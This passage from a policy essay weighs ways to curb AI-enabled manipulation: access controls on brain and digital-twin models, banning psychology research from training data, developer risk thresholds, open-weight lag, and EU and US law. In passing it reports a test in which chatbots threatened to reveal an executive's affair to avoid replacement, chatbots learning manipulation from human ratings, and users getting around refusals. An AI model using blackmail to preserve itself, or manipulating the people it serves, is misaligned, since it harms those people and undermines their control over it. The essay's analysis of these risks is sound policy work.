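|---|---|---|
| dbGaP, the US archive of genetic studies | A committee approves a stated purpose, and researchers can then download the data | Send the weights to approved users |
| UK Biobank, with data on half a million volunteers | Approved researchers analyse the data on the scheme's own online platform | Let approved users query a hosted model |
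| OpenSAFELY, for English medical records | Researchers submit code and receive checked results, without seeing the records | Run a proposed experiment for the user and return only group averages |

Only the last of these would make it hard to use a model to choose messages for one person, because the user would never see individual predictions.

These schemes mostly protect the people in the data, but the danger with TRIBE v2 or Chiron is to people who never took part. A committee could ensure that brain scans were perfectly anonymised and still approve a project whose results helped advertisers exploit other people. It would also have to ask how the trained model would be used, and it would depend on applicants to answer honestly.

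It is also too late to restrict access to many existing datasets. Meta's researchers trained TRIBE v2 on earlier research collections, at least some of which anyone can already download. Restrictions would matter more for large new collections, since the model's accuracy was still rising as the researchers added scans.

A model of one person is easier to control because the organisation that builds it may hold the only copy. Bonagiri and colleagues propose that Diego should be able to find out what his clinic simulates and which data it uses. To use the model to classify him as an insurance risk, the clinic would need a new justification, a review and Diego's consent. They also argue that insurers, employers and platforms should not get a model's output just because the model exists. These rules could keep Diego's therapy transcripts away from the platform, but the platform could still build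 its own model from his spending.

### A ban on psychology in training data

A more radical proposal is to stop AI systems from learning the research at all. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), the law professor Martin Skladany argued that lawmakers should bar behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data. He calls such bans "datarails". They would cover findings such as loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains), anchoring and framing effects. They would also cover research on how brain regions interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

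Developers would have to document what they had removed and disclose a random sample of their training data. Governments could try to extract forbidden knowledge from the models, and hackers could earn bounties for succeeding. Skladany would allow exceptions for some medical, public health and educational tools, if developers kept the educational ones separate from other AI systems and the internet.

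The best argument for banning this material from training data is that safeguards added after training are fragile. Users find ways around refusals, and anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never learned. A ban might also help most against people who can't learn by trial and error. For example, a fraudster with one chance to deceive a finance director could no longer ask the model which biases to exploit. And developers already filter their training data for quality, so removing another category might not take much extra work.

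The nearest experimental evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several LLMs with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the filtered knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological threat text. Safeguards added after training failed far sooner. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by an online search.

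This is good evidence that filtering can work for specialised facts. A model can't work out a laboratory protocol from novels and emails, so removing a fairly small set of documents removes the knowledge. Manipulation is different because ordinary text is full of it. A model can learn from sales letters that people respond to deadlines, and from family arguments that guilt works. Skladany opens with a test in which chatbots found emails about their planned replacement and an executive's affair, and many of them threatened to reveal the affair. Blackmail is a common plot in fiction, so a chatbot could learn about it without a paper on loss aversion.

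Skladany accepts that AI might find human weaknesses without the research, but says this is no reason to do nothing now. However, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary and Williams and colleagues' chatbots have already found such weaknesses without it on a small scale. Psychological tactics also added little overall in the persuasion trials, so a ban would remove knowledge that seems to contribute less to persuasion than a good supply of facts.

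Removing material about manipulation from training data would also take away useful abilities. People ask general chatbots about anxiety, addiction and suspicious messages, so exceptions for specialised tools would not cover most of the help people now get. A model that knows less about manipulation may also be worse at recognising it, in its own answers or in a message that worries a user. In a related study, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding toxic text to a small model's training data made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

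Inspectors would struggle to check compliance. If a developer left 100,000 forbidden papers among 10 billion documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 90% chance of containing none of them (0.99999^10,000). A sample of 300,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and software could search it easily. But inspectors would also have to decide whether a bestseller on decision-making, a marketing course or a news report about a nudge counts as forbidden. Questioning the model wouldn't show whether it was trained on forbidden papers, because it could have learned about loss aversion from any of these other sources or from text written by an older model.

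No one appears to have tested the proposal directly. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with behavioural research and one without, and compare how well they persuade people. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 10,000 people per group, by a version of the sample-size formula used earlier for adverts. That is feasible, since the experiments reported in *Science* had more than 76,000 participants. Until someone runs such a trial, the benefit of a broad ban will be doubtful, and the ban would certainly have drawbacks. It would be easier to justify keeping a narrow category of material, such as rankings of tested scam messages, out of general models.

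### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies can also commit to testing their models for manipulation and restricting the ones that are too good at it. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a model reaches this threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

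If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to strengthen its safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing it. Google also recommends protecting the weights against theft, but not with the strictest measures, reasoning that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society has some ability to defend itself.

King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google based its tests on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. Success at manipulating people on one topic did not predict success on another, so Google tests for manipulation in specific high-stakes settings. Google has published the materials needed to repeat the studies, so outsiders can use them to check other companies' models. A manipulator could use them too, but a firm able to recruit thousands of participants could probably design its own test.

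The threshold has some large gaps. Google hasn't published how far beliefs would have to shift to meet it, so outsiders can't tell whether the 10-point shifts in some trials would count. When deciding on a release, Google may also consider whether rivals offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own model would add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company did the same, safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful company's. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The threshold also covers only misuse by hostile outsiders or thieves, so it doesn't address a product that Google might design to influence its users.

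OpenAI's first safety framework covered persuasion, with a top risk level for content that could "convince almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Recent models had reached "medium" risk when the company stopped testing for persuasion specifically, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

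Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that some of the response has to come from society, but did not accept that this excused the company.

OpenAI's criteria suit a cyberattack or an epidemic much better than a diffuse harm. If manipulation cost 500 million people $400 each, the total would be $200 billion, which is on the scale OpenAI describes. But the losses would build up gradually and many could be refunded, so they could still fail the last criterion. The decision follows fairly well from the criteria, but it is open to question whether a company with a very large audience should choose criteria that leave out slow, widespread harm.

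Manipulation has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it mainly in political terms, with examples such as influence operations and election interference. For the other three risks, OpenAI uses capability levels to help decide whether a model is safe to release. It has none for manipulation, which it thinks companies may control best by monitoring models after release.

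This view has some merit, because a test before release can't show who will send a message or why. But monitoring begins after people are exposed, and a request to rank twenty sales messages looks much the same whether the product is honest or not. The policy may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

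Anthropic also deals with manipulation outside its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic describes the thresholds in the latest version, from July, as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore address manipulation in documents concerned with legal compliance, which suggests that regulation has done more than the companies' own priorities to keep their attention on it.

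### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

Controls on the leading closed models work only until someone releases an equally capable model with open weights. No one seems to have measured this lag for persuasion, so the best available proxy is the lag in hacking ability, which AISI tests regularly. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a leading closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The lag for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months.

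Broader data cited by AISI give a similar range of four to eight months, but the lag varies by model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, performed well below the newest closed models. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities.

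If the persuasiveness of the best models rises by *g* points a year and open models lag by *L* months, people who depend on open models are behind by:

*g* × *L* / 12 points

If *g* were 2 points a year, an invented figure, a lag of four to seven months would keep them 0.7 to 1.2 points behind, only about a tenth of the effect of a typical AI conversation in the *Science* experiments. The gap would be larger if progress were faster, but could be close to zero if gains in persuasiveness now come mostly from instructions and further training, which anyone can apply to an open model. Controls would not delay the use of models like Chiron and HumanLLM, whose weights are already public.

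A lag of a few months would do little to help build defences against manipulation, which tend to take longer than software fixes. The FTC's case against Amazon took 27 months from the first complaint to the settlement, about four to seven times as long as the lag. The lag would be more useful for measurement, since researchers could run a large persuasion trial in that time and tell the public what the next open models can probably do.

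### Companies that already have the data

These controls would do little to restrain a large platform, which can train its own models on its own records without needing permission. The Creative Commons licence on TRIBE v2 doesn't bind Meta, which owns the model. The Keyword reports that Meta has announced no plans to use the model in advertising. It also describes Andromeda, a Meta system that already chooses among millions of adverts in real time, using what users have clicked, watched or ignored to predict how well each advert will perform.

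Meta could run an A/B test to find out whether predicted brain activity improves those choices, but an outside researcher with TRIBE v2 and no sales data could not. Strict access controls might widen this gap, because they would keep models from universities and consumer groups without restricting the platforms' own systems. Giving priority to people who want to test a model's dangers could reduce the problem, but they would still need data that only the platforms have.

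## Laws against manipulative use

A law can restrict what a platform does with its own models and data, which access controls cannot. A law against manipulative use punishes people only for using research to manipulate someone, so they can still study the mind, publish their findings and build models. The EU has taken this approach furthest. Its AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

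### What the AI Act bans

The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how the Commission reads them, though courts may disagree. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system to manipulate people, but only if the case meets all of these conditions:

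1. Technique. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Images flashed too briefly to notice are subliminal, for example, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice is deceptive. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that learn it from human ratings, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did, but makes some allowance for incidental manipulation if the provider took proper precautions.
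2. Distortion of behaviour. The technique aims to change people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group. They can consider a single person if the manipulation is highly personalised, which matters when a system targets only the 2% of users who are susceptible.
3. Impaired decision. The technique appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
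4. Significant harm. The decision causes significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The last condition excludes the most cases. Authorities can consider how many people a practice affects, but the Commission also expects the harm to each person to be significant. A loss of $43, the average refund in the Amazon case, would probably not qualify even if millions of people lost that much. The ban therefore does little about the diffuse harms that make manipulation hard to notice. It also doesn't cover process harm unless a bad outcome is likely. For example, the Commission says the ban does not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

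Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Long-term depression could count as a disability, so this ban might protect Diego. The ban does not cover loneliness, so a case against a companion app that exploits lonely users would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

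Advertising is not manipulative in itself under either ban, and neither is open persuasion with accurate information. But the Commission treats it as manipulation when a company secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices at the moment they are most likely to buy. The platform in Diego's case would do something very close to this, but the ban would apply only if his losses were large enough.

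The Act exempts scientific research, and the Commission specifically mentions studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI. The exemption for product development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not avoid the ban by describing an A/B test on its customers as research.

### Has anyone paid a penalty?

No authority appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under the AI Act. The bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems built into the largest platforms and systems from companies that also made the underlying model. National authorities handle most of the rest, and many were slow to prepare. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national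 contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported. The first big test seems to concern lab incidents rather than manipulation, judging by the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission reviewed 3,791 reported incidents and found that about a fifth might involve a banned practice or something similar. It concluded that the manipulation bans could cover AI-assisted scams, but only if the AI system plausibly caused significant financial harm. The bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, because making a fake image of someone does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

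The EU has since closed that gap by extending the Act, from 2 December 2026, to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These bans should be much easier to enforce, since an investigator needs to show what the system produced rather than how it changed someone's decision. It would be hard to write such a simple rule for manipulation, which often depends on who sends a message and why.

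### Other EU rules

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess and keep to an acceptable level. The code's definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August. These duties are unlikely to cover a specialised model such as TRIBE v2.

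Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, even if this causes no significant harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts were verified. The fine shows that the EU can punish deceptive design when anyone who opens the site can see the deception.

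Article 25 does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, so consumer law governs most sales tactics. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, again without a threshold of significant harm. It is therefore more useful than the AI Act against most dark patterns.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It planned to propose the law in late 2026 but does not appear to have done so yet. An undated article by the Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act "not-yet-published". After the proposal, the European Parliament and member states would have to agree on a text, which usually takes at least a year.

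### The United States

American law relies mostly on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which the FTC enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. On this point, the American rule is better suited to mass manipulation than the EU's new one. But it is difficult to argue that people can't reasonably avoid the effects of an advert they are free to ignore. The FTC also has limited power to obtain money for a first violation of the general ban, which is one reason it relied on a separate law about online subscriptions in the Amazon case.

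Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 on neural data, meaning recordings of a person's brain or nerve activity, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado requires explicit consent to use such data, though Skladany points out that this does not stop AI companies from using published neuroscience. California lets people limit how companies use their neural data, but its definition excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, such as a mood guessed from someone's purchases.

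The United States has no federal law on neural data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would require the FTC to study the subject and recommend rules. It would not ban anything itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### UNESCO and speculative dangers

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for consent and strong protection for neural data, and for similar care with other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It also advises against non-medical uses on children and against monitoring employees' productivity. It is not binding, but it could influence national laws.

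Regulators are giving some attention to techniques that may not work, as they did with subliminal advertising in the 1950s. UNESCO's discussions and the Commission's guidelines both include speculative dangers, such as influencing people through their dreams. Santalu, in *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, doubts that dream hacking can currently change behaviour in a way that would meet the ban's conditions. She also questions the Commission's example of a game that secretly trains players' brains to reveal their bank details. The example probably comes from a study in which researchers learned to match brainwaves to keystrokes, which is a security problem rather than manipulation.

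### An advert chosen by a brain model

Suppose a snack company makes twenty adverts, runs them through TRIBE v2 and broadcasts the one with the strongest predicted response in the brain. Meta's licence forbids commercial use of the model, but few other rules would apply. The table compares this advert with some variations:

| Advert | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Honest snack advert, chosen with the brain model | Probably legal | Probably legal |
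| Same advert, chosen by scanning volunteers | Legal, with duties under data protection law and probably the AI Act | Legal, with extra duties in some states |
| Same advert, with hidden images | Illegal in audiovisual media, even without harm | Possibly deceptive |
| Loan advert that hides the real cost | Illegal under consumer law, and possibly under the AI Act | Deceptive |
| Honest advert, timed for when Diego feels ashamed | Possibly illegal under the AI Act and data protection law | Possibly unfair, but hard to prove |

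Using the brain model removes some duties but otherwise changes none of these answers. Santalu explains that using fMRI or EEG to infer what consumers feel about a brand could count as emotion recognition, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. Even then, the emotion recognition category will cover only systems that infer emotions from people's biometric data. TRIBE v2 needs no data about the viewers, because its input is the advert. For the same reason, neural data laws do not protect the viewers, though they do protect the people whose scans trained the model.

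A company can therefore avoid most of the rules on brain data by replacing its scanner with a model. This gap matters less so far because the model's predictions are much less informative than real scans. It is also unclear whether the law should close the gap, because an honest advert for a harmless product doesn't wrong viewers by provoking a strong response, however the company chose it.

The hidden images are instead illegal because EU media law bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. That ban might also cover the faint pixel changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, if an advertiser used them in a video. An investigator could find the changes by examining the file and would not have to prove that they worked.

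EU law now also requires political adverts to carry a label, and advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them using personal data. A campaign that used a brain model to choose one advert for everybody would need only the label, because it would not be targeting anyone.

Bonagiri and colleagues describe a similar problem with digital twins. Data protection law restricts some automated decisions about people, but a campaign could test its arguments on a model of a voter without making any decision about that voter. They propose that legal duties begin earlier, for example when an organisation starts using a model that could help it influence someone. These duties would apply to the platform in Diego's case before it sent anything, but they would also create more work for his clinic, which uses the same kind of model.

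### Proving that manipulation caused the harm

Laws on use depend on proof, and small effects are hard to prove in individual cases. If a design never puts people off, the share of buyers who bought because of it is:

share caused = (share who buy with the design − share who buy without it) / share who buy with the design

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 11.3% of people accepted the data protection plan without dark patterns and 25.8% accepted it with mild ones. Among people shown the mild version, the dark patterns therefore caused about 56% of the acceptances. The aggressive version caused 73%. By contrast, an advert that raises the share of people who take out a bad loan from 1% to 1.1% causes only 9% of the loans. Someone who sued over one of those loans would usually have to show that the advert more likely than not caused them to take it out, and would probably lose. To pass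 that test, a dark pattern has to more than double the number of buyers, as both versions in the experiment did.

Regulators have an easier task, because they can use evidence about whole groups and the AI Act covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened. But the best evidence is usually in the company's own A/B tests, as it was at Amazon, so a company that never checks how many customers joined by mistake leaves less evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring large platforms to run such checks and keep the results.

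The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the manipulation bans as high and partly subjective. It gives the example of political profiling that significantly affects citizens without significantly harming them. A high threshold keeps the bans from covering charities and health campaigns, but it also means that the AI Act will probably miss most of the small, profitable effects typical of advertising. Consumer law is better suited to those effects when money is involved, but it does not protect voters.

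### People the law can't reach

The AI Act applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, but authorities still have to find the company and collect the fine. That is realistic for a platform with offices and customers in Europe, but much less so for an anonymous fraudster or a foreign influence operation. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European intelligence agency from using AI for propaganda.

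Governments can partly get around this by placing duties on the companies such people depend on. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess how others might deliberately manipulate their services. These duties are more useful against an influence operation that needs a social network to find an audience than against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and contacts victims by email.
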